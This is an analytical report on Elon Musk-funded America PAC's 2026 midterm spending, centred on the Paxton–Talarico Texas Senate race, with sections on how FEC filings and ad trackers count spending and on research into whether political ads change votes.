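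"Attack-heavy" better describes America PAC's work in the fall, at least in Texas, Ohio and Michigan. It doesn't fit the August registration ads, which promoted neither candidate. The evidence is weaker for Maine, New Hampshire and Iowa, because Ecarma's examples come from other states.

### Why attack instead of praise?

America PAC has not publicly explained its preference for attacks. When Axios reported the relaunch, the group's spokesman, Andrew Romeo, praised the party's "top-notch operation" and said America PAC was excited to rejoin it. James Blair, Trump's senior political adviser, talked about getting out the vote. A few days before the election, Musk wrote on X that Democrats planned to end democracy in America if they won control.

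The group's choice of audience probably explains part of this. People who vote for president but skip the midterms may not care much about a Republican senator's record, and a warning about socialists gives them a more urgent reason to vote.

It was also hard to win votes by praising Republicans in 2026. Axios reported that Trump's low approval ratings, especially on the economy and the war with Iran, had put the Republican House majority in danger. Half of Ohio voters already had an unfavorable opinion of Jon Husted, so an ad praising him would have had to change minds, whereas an attack on Brown could work on people who disliked both men.

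Attack ads are also easier to reuse than ads praising a Republican, which need at least some facts about the candidate. America PAC could show the same video of a ruined Pennsylvania in two districts because it contained almost nothing about either Democrat. Reusing ads could save a good deal of work for a group active in more than 40 races, and AI tools made such generic ads even cheaper to produce.

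A super PAC can also take the blame for an ugly ad that might make a candidate look mean. Collins's answer about America PAC's spending in Maine shows how easily a candidate can keep some distance from what an outside group pays for, although she was talking about printed material, and Davis does not describe its content.

How well negative ads work is a separate question, and a group may choose them because its consultants believe in them.

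### Comparison with other super PACs

Leading the Future, by comparison, ran mostly positive ads, and about 31% of its spending by late June 2026 went toward opposing Alex Bores. Ecarma's account suggests that America PAC spent a larger share on attacks, but he gives no percentage.

The parties' own super PACs are harder to compare on this measure because much of what they announce is airtime reservations. Washington Examiner's *Senate Republicans to blitz midterm map with $300 million in ad spending* (2026) reported in April that the Senate Leadership Fund planned to spend an initial $342 million in eight states, with $236 million to defend Republican seats and $106 million for states with Democratic senators. A super PAC can reserve airtime months before it decides what the ads will say, so these figures do not show how much of the money paid for attacks.

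America PAC's $171 million, which also covered House races, was half of what the Senate Leadership Fund initially planned to spend. But Musk also funded the Senate Leadership Fund, so his influence on the Senate elections was larger than America PAC's spending suggests. Birenbaum and Serrano (2026), in *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton*, reported on 15 October that his money had transformed the Texas race, where the fund had taken over the airwaves with ads supporting Paxton. America PAC could leave television to other groups partly because Musk was funding them too.

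## America PAC's ads against James Talarico in Texas

America PAC spent more of its first midterm money in Texas than in any other state. Musk has large business interests there, including SpaceX's headquarters and several of its rocket and Starlink facilities. The Republican Senate candidate, Ken Paxton, also badly needed the help.

Paxton's Democratic opponent, James Talarico, was a 37-year-old state representative from the Austin area. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) describes him as a former public school teacher and Presbyterian seminarian who campaigned on affordability, public education and wealthy donors' influence on politics. He won the Democratic primary in March with 52.4% of the vote, ahead of Representative Jasmine Crockett. Paxton, the state's attorney general, emphasized immigration enforcement and his closeness to President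 Trump.

Texas was a difficult state for any Democrat to win. Trump had carried it by nearly 14 points in 2024, and no Democrat had won a statewide election there since 1994.

### Paxton's nomination and his shortage of money

Paxton won the nomination over John Cornyn, a senator for more than 20 years. Neither man got a majority in the March primary. Trump endorsed Paxton on 19 May, a week before the runoff. KSAT's *Ken Paxton wins US Senate Republican nomination over incumbent John Cornyn* (2026) reports that Paxton won the runoff by 885,949 votes to 501,725, or 64% to 36%.

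Republican leaders had warned that Paxton could lose the seat. The Texas House, which Republicans controlled, had impeached him in 2023, although the state Senate acquitted him. But it is not clear that Cornyn would have done better. In late August, the Republican pollster Overton Insights asked voters about both men, and each trailed Talarico by 43% to 44%. (Cornyn had been out of the race for three months by then, and nobody was running ads against him.)

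Paxton was also far behind in fundraising. Talarico had raised $72 million by early September and Paxton $16.8 million, according to *Elon Musk's super PAC starts spending to boost Ken Paxton in Texas* (Hammann, 2026). From July through September, Talarico raised $64 million, a record for a Senate race, while Paxton raised $18 million. If Hammann's totals run to the end of June, as the filing schedule suggests, Talarico had raised about $136 million by the end of September and Paxton about $35 million.

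Earlier Texas Democrats had lost despite raising more money than their opponents. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Beto O'Rourke raised nearly $45 million more than Senator Ted Cruz in 2018 and lost by 2.6 points. Colin Allred raised nearly $21 million more than Cruz in 2024 and lost by 8.5 points.

Paxton also entered the general election at a disadvantage because Texans had already seen a great deal of Republican advertising against him in the primary, at no cost to Talarico. Texans for a Conservative Majority, a super PAC supporting Cornyn, spent about $25 million opposing Paxton, The Texas Tribune reported. Paxton's largest outside supporter at that stage, Lone Star Liberty PAC, had spent less than $1 million on the race.

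Schouten and Svitek wrote for CNN in early September that Texas Republicans had spent months waiting anxiously for national groups to help Paxton. The Republicans hoped Musk's first payments would encourage others to spend. A super PAC associated with Cruz had also begun to do more for Paxton.

### America PAC's spending from August to November

America PAC's first spending in Texas was all on printing. Most of it came on 20 August, a few days before other Republican groups began running television ads against Talarico.

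The group then moved into digital ads. By about 5 September, it had spent $1.4 million on digital media and printing against Talarico, according to The Texas Tribune. Six days later, WBAP's *Musk-Backed PAC Adds $2.4M To Paxton Fight As GOP Spending Tops $12M* (2026) put its reported spending in the race at nearly $2.4 million, almost ten times the amount in the first filing.

| Date in 2026 | America PAC's Texas spending | What the figure covers |
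|---|---|---|
| 31 August | $247,595 | Printing, for Paxton and against Talarico |
| About 5 September | $1.4 million | Digital media and printing, against Talarico |
| 11 September | Nearly $2.4 million | All reported spending for Paxton and against Talarico |
| 3 November | Probably more than $32 million | An estimate from Musk's total spending on the race |

The last row is much less certain than the others because it is Mesa's total for Musk's Texas spending minus his known gifts to other groups. Some of the remainder could have gone to those groups in late October, in which case America PAC spent less than $32 million.

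A large increase after mid-September is plausible in any case, because most of America PAC's money arrived then. ABC News' *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP’s hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026) reported that Musk gave the group more than $76 million in the third quarter. He must have given another $90 million or so in the first two weeks of October to reach his mid-October total. The group then had only three weeks to spend it across more than 40 races.

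### How much of the money paid for attacks

About half of the Texas money in America PAC's first filing went toward opposing Talarico. The Washington Examiner lists $123,000 for materials opposing him and another $123,000 for Paxton, which together make up nearly all of the $247,595 total.

The two amounts are identical probably because the group attributed half the cost of the same mailers to each candidate, as it had done with some payments in 2024, so the even split is poor evidence of what the mailers said.

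The September figures suggest that the group shifted toward attacks after splitting its money equally between opposing Talarico and supporting Paxton. It spent $1.4 million against Talarico, and WBAP reported a total of $2.4 million several days later. On these numbers, attacks made up at least 58% of the spending.

This result is uncertain because the Tribune may have used "against Talarico" loosely for everything the group had spent on the race, and WBAP's headline could mean that the $2.4 million was new money on top of earlier payments. Neither outlet reported how the September money was split between printing and digital ads. The shift would fit with the crude attack ads America PAC ran against Democrats in several other states that fall.

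### What the group said about Talarico

America PAC made its case against Talarico most openly on X, Musk's social media platform. Hammann counted four posts about him between Tuesday and Friday in the first week of September, in which the group accused him of "running from his radical past" and of posing as a moderate "to trick Texas voters into electing him." According to CNN, the group had also argued in posts over the preceding weeks that his views were out of touch.

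These claims are hard to check because they are mostly about motives, and no public record can show whether a candidate is trying to trick people. Whether he is "radical" is also a matter of judgment. A narrower claim that Talarico invented new priorities for a statewide race would be unconvincing for at least one of his main themes, public education, because he had been a public school teacher before he ran for the Senate.

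Andrew Romeo, America PAC's spokesman, told the *New York Times* that if Democrats won, America risked becoming "a socialist, woke and borderless country." His prediction was about what the whole party would do with power, so it would have applied equally to a much more conservative Democrat than Talarico.

Other Republican groups made a more specific accusation in their television ads. Most of these ads were about Talarico's vote against a 2025 state law that banned people and entities tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from buying land in Texas. He did cast that vote, but it does not establish that he wanted hostile governments to own Texas land. The law restricts individuals as well as organizations, and a legislator could object to that part while agreeing that the Chinese government should not buy land there.

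Another television ad ended with "For They/Them, Not You," a slogan reused from Trump's 2024 campaign. That campaign had said Kamala Harris was "for they/them" to suggest that she cared more about transgender people than about most voters. America PAC did not pay for this ad or the land ads, but its mailers and posts reached Texans during the same weeks, and few voters would have kept track of which group was behind which message.

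### The much larger sums from other groups

MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, announced $10 million for the race on 5 September. Fortune (2026) called this the PAC's first significant spending in a major general election contest that year and took it as a sign that a once-safe seat had become competitive. The money went to streaming television and digital ads, half praising Paxton and half attacking Talarico. WBAP reported that two major Republican groups had together spent over $12 million by 11 September, which matches MAGA Inc.'s $10 million plus America PAC's $2.4 million.

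A day later, KLIF's *$51.3M GOP Push Backs Paxton, Hits Talarico* (2026) reported that a Republican group had reserved an estimated $51.3 million of television advertising in Texas. The "they/them" ad was part of this campaign. The sponsor was almost certainly Texas PAC, a super PAC only a few weeks old that had just received a very large transfer.

ABC News traced that transfer to Musk. On 9 September he gave $75 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which sent the same amount to Texas PAC the next day. On 23 September he gave the fund $83 million, and it passed that on a day later. The fund could therefore help Paxton without taking money from Republicans in other close races.

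This route also delayed disclosure. A Texan who saw one of the ads in mid-September could see the name "Texas PAC" on the screen but could not find out who had paid for it. Texas PAC's mid-October report named the Senate Leadership Fund as the source of the $158 million. To connect the money to Musk, reporters had to notice that he had given the fund the same two sums one day before each transfer. The ads ran for about a month before the source of the money became public, though a 501(c)(4) could have kept it hidden permanently.

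America PAC's share of the outside money for Paxton depends on the date. On 11 September, it accounted for 19% of the $12.4 million that it and MAGA Inc. had spent. Adding the $51.3 million television reservation reduces that to 4%. A rough estimate for the whole campaign looks like this:

| Group | Amount | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas PAC | $158 million | Money from the Senate Leadership Fund in September | 75% |
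| America PAC | $32 million | Estimated spending on the race | 15% |
| MAGA Inc. | $10 million | Ads announced on 5 September | 5% |
| Lone Star Liberty PAC | $10 million | Musk's gift | 5% |

The table mixes money received with money spent because a complete count of spending would require every group's final reports. It also leaves out smaller supporters, such as the Cruz-linked super PAC and Fellowship PAC, a crypto group that helped Paxton in the primary. Including them would make America PAC's share a little smaller.

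Musk provided about $200 million of the $210 million in the table, or 95%, most of it through groups other than America PAC.

### Comparing the two sides

One of Talarico's early ad buys for the general election cost $4.4 million, nearly twice what America PAC had spent in Texas by 11 September. In the ad, he talked about affordability while leaving a grocery store.

Paxton's side probably had more money by the end. The four groups in the table and Paxton's own fundraising up to September account for about $245 million. Talarico's campaign raised over $146 million in total. Outside groups also spent money for Talarico, so the gap was smaller than the difference between these two figures.

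Republican money also bought less airtime per dollar. In the last 60 days before a general election, federal law requires stations to sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates, but super PACs pay market prices, which rise when many groups want the same slots. Talarico controlled his own money and got the discount, while most of the money for Paxton came from groups that paid market prices and could not legally plan their ads with his campaign.

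### "Texas is not for sale"

Talarico, who had been feuding with Musk for some time, answered him in an ad that his campaign posted on X on 22 October, a week after the new filings became public. Political Wire's *James Talarico Campaign Ad Targets Elon Musk* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that the ad criticized Musk's record spending for Paxton and told him, "Texas is not for sale."

The ad fit well with what Talarico had been saying all year about wealthy donors. Before October, he could make that argument only in general terms. With the filings, which came less than three weeks before the election, he could cite one very famous donor and an exact sum.

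Critics could reply that Talarico's own campaign was well funded. About half of what he had raised by July came from people who had given less than $200, which supports his claim to depend on ordinary donors, but the rest came from larger contributions. He had also accepted about $547,800 from PACs, nearly the same as Paxton's $554,600. These were contributions to the campaign itself, which the law limits, and they made up less than 1% of Talarico's fundraising. A candidate can consistently accept such contributions and object to one man spending $200 million, though one who condemned all PAC money would have had more trouble explaining them.

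Republicans could also point out that Musk was not an outsider, since he lived in Texas and his companies employed people there. As a resident, he had as much right as anyone to support a Senate candidate, and Talarico's slogan was really an objection to the amount of money involved.

### The result

Talarico won by 5,447,080 votes to 4,250,704, or 55.1% to 43.0%. He was the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since Lloyd Bentsen in 1988.

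His 12-point margin surprised almost everyone. The main polling averages had him ahead by about three points on the eve of the election. Some polls had shown a larger lead, and others a tie.

Several pollsters surveyed Texas both before America PAC's first spending on 20 August and after it. Comparing each pollster with its own earlier results avoids some of the differences in method between them:

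| Pollster | June to mid-August | September | Last poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Tied | Talarico +6 | Talarico +7 |
| Emerson College | Paxton +1 | Talarico +1 | Talarico +2 |
| Texas Southern University | Talarico +2 | Talarico +1 | Talarico +2 |
| Beacon Research/Shaw & Co. (registered voters) | Talarico +3 | Talarico +7 | Talarico +6 |
| ReconMR/Siena | Talarico +4 | Talarico +6 | Talarico +4 |

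Talarico's average lead in these polls grew from 1.6 points in the summer to 4.2 in September, and it was still 4.2 in the last polls. The polls show no sign that Paxton gained ground as the Republican money arrived, but he might have fallen further behind without it, since Talarico was advertising heavily in the same weeks. The changes are small compared with the margins of error, and the polls underestimated Talarico by so much that they may have missed real movement in either direction.

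The vote totals are a better measure of America PAC's turnout effort. Trump received about 6.4 million votes in Texas in 2024, and Paxton received only two thirds as many. Turnout always falls in a midterm, but Talarico won more votes than Kamala Harris did there in 2024. Some Trump voters had probably switched sides, so Paxton seems to have had a problem that getting Trump voters to the polls could not solve.

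Musk's companies did not bring him much local support either. Talarico carried Cameron County, where SpaceX launches its largest rockets, by 68% to 30%, and Bastrop County, where the company makes Starlink equipment, by 54% to 43%.

Paxton's weaknesses do not fully explain his loss. Democrats also won every other statewide office on the Texas ballot, including the governorship. Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had not been through an impeachment or a bitter runoff. A Republican with a cleaner record than Paxton's might have lost by less, but the party's losses across the state suggest he would still have lost.

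In *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas*, Barrett (2026) treats the race as the main failure of Musk's midterm spending. By her count, more than two fifths of his money went to Texas. The spending gave Talarico material for an ad, but he already led most polls when the ad appeared, which weakens the title's suggestion that the spending helped him. The day after the election, Musk joked on X that his "election-interfering space lasers didn't work this time."

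## WIRED's daily tracker and how ad spending is counted

In October 2026, about a month before the election, WIRED launched a tracker of America PAC's spending. Political Wire quoted WIRED on 7 October as saying that the tracker updates daily and covers everything from individual races to Musk's overall influence on the midterms. The tracker draws on the PAC's FEC filings, which list its payments for ads, mailers and texts.

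Anyone can look up these filings, but few voters would want to add them up. The Washington Examiner found that America PAC's first midterm filing had 44 entries, including one of just $500 for Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey congressman.

The tracker follows only America PAC, so it measures that committee's work better than Musk's influence. In Texas, for example, most of his money paid for ads by Texas PAC, which reports them in its own filings.

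### From a payment to a number on a tracker

A tracker that updates every day can still be four days behind the ads it counts. If a super PAC's mailer against a Senate candidate reaches voters on a Monday in September, the group has until Wednesday to send the FEC a 48-hour report. According to the FEC's *About campaign finance data*, most reports arrive electronically, and the agency adds summary data to its databases within 48 hours of receiving them. The FEC also releases raw filings before its staff process them, and a tracker that uses these can be faster.

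The tracker's software then requests all the entries under the committee's ID number and adds them up by race, candidate, and whether the group marked them "support" or "oppose". Most mistakes happen in this step, because the FEC's data can contain the same expenditure several times.

One cause is amendments. When a group files a corrected report, the original entries stay in the FEC's download file. The FEC's *Independent expenditures file description* warns that this inflates totals unless the user removes the duplicates. The other cause is that super PACs must report each independent expenditure again in their next regular report.

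### One expenditure counted three times

In this invented example, Example PAC spends $100,000 on a Senate race in September 2026. It pays $60,000 for mailers opposing Smith, which reach voters on 8 September, and $40,000 for digital ads supporting Jones, which start on 16 September. It misspells the printer's name in its first 48-hour report, so it files an amendment.

| Document | Date filed | Mailers opposing Smith | Digital ads supporting Jones |
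|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour report | 10 September | $60,000 | |
| Amendment to that report | 14 September | $60,000 | |
| Another 48-hour report | 18 September | | $40,000 |
| Regular quarterly report | 15 October | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| **Careless sum** | | **$180,000** | **$80,000** |
| **Actual spending** | | **$60,000** | **$40,000** |

A careless sum counts the mailers three times and the digital ads twice, for a total of $260,000. It also raises the share of Example PAC's spending that went to opposing Smith from the correct 60% to 69%, only because the group misspelled a name on the report about the mailers but not on the other report.

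One simple way to count the spending correctly is to use only the latest version of each 48-hour report. Another is to use only the regular reports, as the FEC does for its own totals by candidate. jonthegeek's *fec_get_schedules_schedule_e*, a programmer's guide that reproduces the FEC's documentation, explains that those totals leave out the fast reports to avoid double counting. The totals are more reliable but slow. In the example, they would have shown nothing until the middle of October, too late for a tracker that updates daily.

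The fast reports also have gaps. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a committee that spends less than $10,000 on an election up to the 20th day before it can wait to report the spending in its next regular report. The FEC's *Independent Expenditure Table 1* for the 2024 cycle lists one committee that spent $953 in two years, which a tracker that relied on fast reports would probably have missed. Such small sums hardly matter for America PAC. A bigger problem is that no fast report was required for ads that first reached the public on 2 or 3 November. A complete total would use the regular reports for the period they cover and add the fast reports only for later dates.

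### Duplicates that are hard to recognize

The FEC labels each version of a fast report "current", "past" or "unknown", according to its *Version methodology*. A filter on the FEC's website hides past versions, which would remove Example PAC's original report and leave its amendment.

The filter does not hide the unknown versions, which can arise when a group mistakenly submits a correction as a new report. If Example PAC had done that, the filter might have left both reports in place, and the mailers would have counted as $120,000 even before the quarterly report. A person then has to compare the entries and decide whether they describe one payment or two.

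Deleting every entry that repeats an earlier payee, date and amount can remove real spending. In 2024, America PAC reported two $40,000 entries that matched in all three, one for Trump and one for Harris. Software following that rule would have deleted one of them and missed half the money. The FEC recommends sorting by targeted candidate as well as by group and date, which would keep the two entries separate.

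The data can also include negative amounts. The FEC's documentation has a sample result of −$17,348.50, presumably a refund or a correction. Leaving these amounts out would make the total too high.

### Musk Money Watch

*Musk Money Watch*, a site run by the advocacy group Guardrails Action, also tracks America PAC through FEC data. The site is openly hostile to Musk, but its figures are fairly easy to check because it explains where they come from. It uses the latest version of each fast report and adds raw filings that the FEC has not yet processed.

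Every Schedule E entry includes the group's running total for the race in that calendar year. For each race, the site displays the total from America PAC's most recent entry, which avoids most of the adding. Example PAC's running total would have been $60,000 on the first report and its amendment, and $100,000 on the next report, so the latest figure would be correct without removing duplicates.

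This method relies on the group having added up its own spending correctly. It could also produce an outdated total if a group amended an old report after filing newer ones, because the amendment would be the last entry to arrive. The running total also restarts every January, although the site labels it "cycle spending". This hardly matters for America PAC, which made almost no independent expenditures in 2025.

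A more serious limitation is that the running total combines support and opposition. The site's table names the candidates America PAC reported supporting but has no column for those it opposed. For Texas, a reader would see Paxton's name next to a sum that included money spent attacking Talarico. The FEC data can separate support from opposition, except when America PAC splits one payment between both candidates.

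### Platform archives and the Political Advertising Atlas

Meta, Google and Snapchat publish data on the political ads they carry. Their archives are the best source for the content of online ads. Bellingcat used Google's archive to study the AI super PACs, and Ecarma used Meta's for both Build American AI and America PAC.

The archives also contain ads that do not appear in the FEC's fast reports. In August 2026, NBC News found America PAC's voter registration ads by searching Meta's data, as Political Wire reported on 28 August. The ads promoted no candidate, so they were missing from the group's first fast report, which covered printing costs, according to CNN. Neither the fast reports nor Meta's archive alone would have shown both the ads and the printing that month.

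Campaign Tracker's *Midterms*, also known as the Political Advertising Atlas, puts several archives on one map. It uses data from Who Targets Me, an organization that tracks online political advertising, and updates every day. The map covers 33,634 ZIP code areas and includes Meta, Google and Snapchat, with partial data from Reddit and nothing from X. The lack of data from X is awkward for anyone studying Musk, who owns it. (America PAC's ordinary posts there would not be in an ad archive in any case.)

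The atlas's local amounts are estimates, although they look very precise. One setting divides nationwide ad budgets among places by population. Ohio has about 3.5% of the US population, so a nationwide campaign costing $1 million would add roughly $35,000 to the state's total, even if the platform had shown most of the ads elsewhere. According to the site, an advertiser may also target a place where few people end up seeing the ad.

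The atlas's spending figures for different audiences can overlap, so they cannot be added together. If an advertiser spends $100,000 on Meta, with 70% going to ads aimed at people interested in farming and 60% to ads aimed at people over 50, the atlas will list $70,000 for farming and $60,000 for age, even though some of the ads used both criteria. The atlas can also show that an advertiser uploaded its own list of people to reach, as America PAC did for its registration ads, but not who was on the list.

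### AdImpact and the Wesleyan Media Project

AdImpact is the commercial firm behind most published totals of political ad spending. Axios' *2026 midterm elections projected to set new advertising record* (2025) describes AdImpact's coverage as broadcast and cable television, streaming, radio, satellite, and most large digital platforms, including X. AdImpact leaves out direct mail and digital ads on much of the wider web.

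Because AdImpact's data leaves out mail, it probably would have included none of America PAC's first $800,000 of spending, which was for printing. The Senate Leadership Fund concentrated on television, which AdImpact covers well. Comparing the two groups by AdImpact's figures would therefore make America PAC look smaller than it was.

But AdImpact's data cover state elections, which an FEC-based tracker misses because the FEC covers only federal races. For example, the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), an analysis of those data, found that Public First Action, the nonprofit that Anthropic helps fund, had spent $2.5 million on ads promoting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida.

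AdImpact estimates what ads cost, and some of its totals include airtime that groups have reserved but not yet used. *The 2026 Political Ad Tally So Far* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that by mid-October Republican-aligned outside groups had aired nearly $750 million of ads in Senate general elections and reserved another $200.5 million. Counting the reservations raises their total by 27%. Groups can still cancel or move reserved ads, so the reserved amount is less certain.

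Even accurate dollar totals don't measure how many ads people saw, because candidates pay lower rates than outside groups. Democratic Senate candidates had spent $302.8 million on aired ads by then, and Republican candidates $89 million. AdImpact noted that Democrats' broadcast dollars had "generally gone further", which offset part of the Republican advantage in most races.

The Wesleyan Media Project, run by political scientists, uses AdImpact's data and cost estimates. It also has people watch television ads and record which issues each ad mentions. The issue analysis in its August release did not cover digital or streaming ads.

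### Why the totals range from $7 billion to $12 billion

In August, The Desk's *Political ad spending reaches $6.1 billion as 2026 midterm cycle accelerates* (2026) reported AdImpact's total for the cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project also used AdImpact's data, but its total through 9 August was $2.98 billion, less than half as much.

Wesleyan counted only ads in elections for the House, the Senate and governor. AdImpact's total also covers other state and local races and includes issue ads, even some from the government. Barrett Media's *Political Advertising For 2026 Election Cycle Already Past $1 Billion* reported that the first billion dollars included more than $104 million on health care issues and more than $74 million from the Department of Homeland Security.

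The gap was still large in late October. On 29 October, the Wesleyan Media Project announced that spending through 25 October had passed $7 billion. Two days earlier, *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $11.21 Billion* (Katz, 2026) had reported AdImpact's higher total, which included reservations for the final week.

The final count was higher again. Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026) quotes it from CNBC, and Greenwood (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, breaks down AdImpact's figures by type of race: nearly $3.4 billion for the Senate, $2.6 billion for governors, $2.4 billion for the House and about $3 billion for races further down the ballot. These figures explain most of the distance between Wesleyan's total and AdImpact's:

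| Part of the final total | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| House, Senate and governor, through 25 October (Wesleyan) | $7.0 billion |
| The same offices, after 25 October | $1.4 billion |
| Races further down the ballot | $3.0 billion |
| Everything else, probably mostly issue ads | $0.6 billion |
| **Total** | **$12.1 billion** |

The second row is AdImpact's total for the same three offices minus Wesleyan's. It is probably a little too high, since Wesleyan said only that spending had passed $7 billion. The calculation also assumes that Wesleyan counted the same kinds of races in October as in August. On these numbers, about 70% of the gap comes from differences in what each organization included, and the rest is mostly timing. Wesleyan's *2026 Elections* (2026) page dates its last pre-election release to 30 October, so that release could not have captured spending in the final days.

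Headlines added to the confusion. On 11 November, Political Wire's *Political Ad Spending Neared $12 Billion for Midterms* (2026) summarized a report whose figure was "more than $11 billion". AdImpact had also forecast $11.6 billion for the whole cycle, which readers could easily mistake for money already spent. The forecast was about 4% too low.

Some much smaller totals are also correct. Greenwood's mid-October figure of $3.8 billion covered only ads in House and Senate races. On the same day, Political Wire's *Spending by Outside Groups Crosses $1 Billion* (2026) quoted a *Washington Post* count of $1.2 billion, which covered only outside groups' ads in competitive congressional races. The *Post*'s count is probably the most useful for judging how much groups like America PAC mattered. In more than 70% of those races, outside groups paid for over half of the advertising.

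America PAC's $171 million includes mail and texts, while AdImpact's $12.06 billion total for ad spending leaves out mail. The group's share of the advertising that AdImpact measures must therefore have been smaller than the 1.4% obtained by dividing the first figure by the second.

### Counting a nonprofit's issue ads

Spending on Build American AI's data center campaign is hard to count with any of these methods. FEC records do not cover the group's issue ads, and the Wesleyan Media Project's totals exclude them because they are not tied to a particular race. AdImpact may have recorded many of them, but its published breakdown groups them with everyone else's issue ads in the $0.6 billion of other spending.

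Four campaigns show how uneven the coverage is:

| Ads | FEC fast reports | Meta's archive | AdImpact's total | Wesleyan's race totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America PAC's August mailers | Yes | No | No | No |
| America PAC's voter registration ads on Meta | No | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Public First Action's ads for Donalds in Florida | No | Only any that ran on Meta | Yes | Yes |
| Build American AI's data center ads on Facebook | No | Yes | Probably | No |

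Meta's archive is the most useful source for Build American AI, but it covers only Meta's platforms, so it can't show the campaign's total spending. Someone with access to AdImpact's detailed data could look up the group and get an estimate for television and the large digital platforms, but this would leave out mailers and ads on smaller websites.

Researchers have had this problem with nonprofits before. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Dark Money on TV in the 2024 Elections* counted more than $276 million in television ads by groups that do not disclose their donors. Vandewalker's figure for all dark money in that cycle was $1.9 billion, about seven times as much. Wesleyan's count covered only federal races and left out local cable, streaming, digital platforms and radio. It also excluded ads from super PACs that had received money from nondisclosing groups.

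Build American AI plans to do research and grassroots work and to seek news coverage. These activities may influence people as much as an ad does, but they are not advertising, so even a tracker that captured every ad would not include their cost.

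## What research shows about whether such ads move votes

Most experiments on political advertising find small effects or no detectable effect. Television ads about less familiar candidates seem to do somewhat better, and even a small effect can decide a close race. Election results alone can't show whether ads move votes, because groups buy most of their ads where the race is already close. Choosing at random who sees the ads is a better test, but few campaigns agree to it. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* observes that no candidate will willingly stop television advertising just to test it.

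### Digital ads in 2020 and 2022

Acronym, a left-leaning 501(c)(4), agreed to withhold its ads from a random group of voters. In the eight months before the 2020 presidential election, it spent $8.9 million on digital ads meant to turn people in five battleground states against Donald Trump. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) used voter records to compare turnout among the 1.7 million people Acronym targeted and the 288,000 it left out. Acronym considered everyone in both groups persuadable, and they tended to follow politics less closely than average.

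People whom Facebook could match to Acronym's list received an average of 754 ads. Overall turnout changed by only −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning toward Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning toward Trump. The interval for the difference between these two changes was about zero to 1.4 points.

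These figures probably understate the effect on people who saw the ads, because Facebook matched only 60% of the targeted group. The researchers also had to leave out everyone over 55 because records were lost. A more basic limitation is that the study could not detect people who switched from Trump to Biden, since voter records show who voted but not for whom.

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and removed ads. Working with Meta, they recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign, Meta replaced all political ads in some of these users' feeds with ads about other things. The other Facebook users saw an average of 23 political ads a week.

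Allcott and colleagues found no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarization. For vote choice, they estimated that full exposure to Facebook ads gained a party two net votes for every 100 of its own supporters who saw them. A net vote is a one-vote change in the margin, so a person who switches candidates counts as two. The confidence interval ran from −0.2 to 4.2, so the true effect may well have been zero.

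Campaigns had mostly shown these ads to people who already agreed with them. Of the presidential ads, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about attack ads aimed at undecided voters.

The study also cannot rule out that the ads were worth buying. Its data are compatible with as many as 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, while an earlier study of television ads found about six. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers concluded that the ads had a minimal effect on politics at most, but that their low price, about 2.5 cents per viewing, may have made them worthwhile.

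Turnout ads may be able to do more in a midterm, when many people who vote for president stay home. Equis, a research group that focuses on Latino voters, tested digital ads with the Democratic group Priorities in 2022. The ads, in English and Spanish on YouTube and streaming television, raised turnout by 1.2 percentage points among voters in the chosen ZIP codes. Equis helped run the program, so it had an interest in a good result, and it acknowledged that similar experiments often find no effect. Still, the result is encouraging evidence for the kind of turnout work that America PAC planned, at least if a group keeps asking people to vote over several weeks.

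Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured persuasion by digital ads in a 2018 Florida House race. Because individual ballots are secret, they randomized by precinct and used actual vote totals. The ads appeared more than 1.1 million times but had only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

Ads meant to keep people from voting may be an exception. PsyPost's *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* describes a study of anonymous ads that encouraged boycotts or gave false instructions, such as telling people they could vote by text message. Someone who believes such an instruction can lose their vote without changing their opinions. But the sponsors disproportionately targeted non-White voters in certain battleground counties, and because the ads were not randomly assigned, it is difficult to separate their effect from other reasons for low turnout there.

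### Canvassing, mail and television

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine experiments of their own on personal contact, and the average effect was again zero.

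They found two exceptions. Contact long before the election could change minds, but the effect faded. Campaigns also had some success when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find voters who cared about it. Their brief for practitioners, *What Campaigns Need to Know* (2017), describes how Working America, a labor group, ran early experiments to find receptive voters. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the usual way of choosing whom to visit. America PAC paid for voter data consulting, but it has not said publicly whether it ran similar experiments.

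*The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports on 59 online experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Some people watched one or two of 49 real campaign ads, while others saw a car insurance ad. The political ads moved people's rating of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of statistical noise) of 0.7 points.

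People answered the survey right after watching, so the effect had no time to fade. But a real campaign shows its ads many times. The pollster Mark Mellman compared small tests of this kind to feeding someone a single potato chip and then checking their health. That objection does not apply to the Acronym experiment, in which people received hundreds of ads.

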